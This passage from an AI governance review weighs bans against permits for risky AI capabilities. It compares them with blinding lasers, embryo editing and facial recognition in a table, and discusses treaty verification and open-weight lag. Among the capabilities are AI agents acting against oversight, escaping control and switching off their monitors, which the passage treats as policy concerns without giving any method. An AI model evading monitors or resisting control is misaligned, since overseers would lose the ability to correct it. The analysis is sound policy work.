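The comparison with nuclear material fails in three ways. First, chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Second, trained models have no nuclear counterpart, because a company that releases a model still has it and cannot take it back, whereas a state that gives away plutonium has less of it. Third, the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics, so the 8 kilograms that inspectors watch for today will still be roughly the right figure in 2036, but a compute threshold written today will be out of date by then.

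Some works in the review are more hopeful. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that governments could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than past nuclear arms control agreements if they focused on hardware and developed the verification methods in advance. That seems plausible for large training runs, but much less so for abilities that open-weight models already have.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, in part because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze development while American companies were ahead would raise the same suspicion. Governments also still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima.

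### The capabilities and the banned technologies side by side

The table uses the eight questions to compare the four capabilities with three technologies from earlier sections. Entries marked with an asterisk are judgments on which informed people could reasonably disagree.

| | Severity | Do safeguards work? | Substitute for the benefit | Clear boundary? | Entrenched? | Can anyone detect violations? | Moral or rights objection | Who can build it? |
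|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Permanent injury, one person at a time | Poorly: goggles block only known wavelengths | Other weapons, dazzlers | Mostly, by design purpose | No | Poorly: no inspectors | Strong | Few states, more expected |
| Embryo editing | Grave for a child, and heritable | Unproven | Embryo testing, for most couples | Yes, at implantation | No | Poorly | Strong | Some skilled laboratories* |
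| Live facial recognition | Loss of anonymity, largely reversible* | For accuracy yes, for mass tracking disputed | Ordinary policing* | Fairly clear | In Britain, increasingly | Partly, from police records | Strong | Any force that buys it |
| Help with biological weapons | Extreme, irreversible* | Partly, on company servers* | Vetted access for scientists* | No | The weapons help, no* | On company servers only | Strong | Few companies, then many |
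| Cyberattack | High, often reparable* | Partly, on company servers* | Poor: defenders need it* | No | Yes | On company servers only | Weak against the skill* | Few companies, then many |
| Automated AI research | Unknown, possibly extreme* | Unproven | Human researchers, slower | No | Yes | Only with inside access* | Weak so far* | Few companies |
| Acting against oversight | Unknown, possibly irreversible* | Partly, and weakening | None needed | For conduct, not for ability* | No | Less reliably than before | Strong* | Anyone who trains capable agents* |

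In the first section's model, the severity of a possible harm alone favors neither banning nor permitting a technology. But greater severity makes being wrong about safeguards more harmful, which matters most for pathogens and for agents that escape control.

The capabilities differ more clearly in the evidence for their safeguards. Companies can measure how well filters stop people who want help with pathogens or hacking, which points towards permits as long as the model stays on a guarded server. For automated research and agents that evade oversight, nobody can yet show that safeguards would hold in a much stronger model. This points towards a ban on developing these capabilities further, preferably a moratorium, since the evidence may improve.

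Judged by the available substitutes, bans suit weapons help for unvetted users and evasion of oversight, since the public would lose little. Permits suit cyber skills and automated research, which have large benefits and which companies already depend on. The blurred boundary favours permits in all four cases, except for rules about conduct, such as a ban on letting an agent switch off its monitor. Moral objections support a ban on weapons help and on machines that resist control. They add little to the case against the other two, where people mostly object to the possible consequences.

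Poor detection weakens permits as much as bans. Someone who downloads an AI model and strips out its safeguards evades the licence conditions as well as the ban, so in the formal model leakage rises as m falls. Before an AI model exists, a large training run is visible, and detecting it would help enforce either kind of rule.

A ban is more practical when there are few frontier developers, but only for abilities that no released model has. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models and a treaty takes two years to negotiate, a ban on an ability that a closed model already has would come at least 17 months after people could download an open-weight model with that ability.
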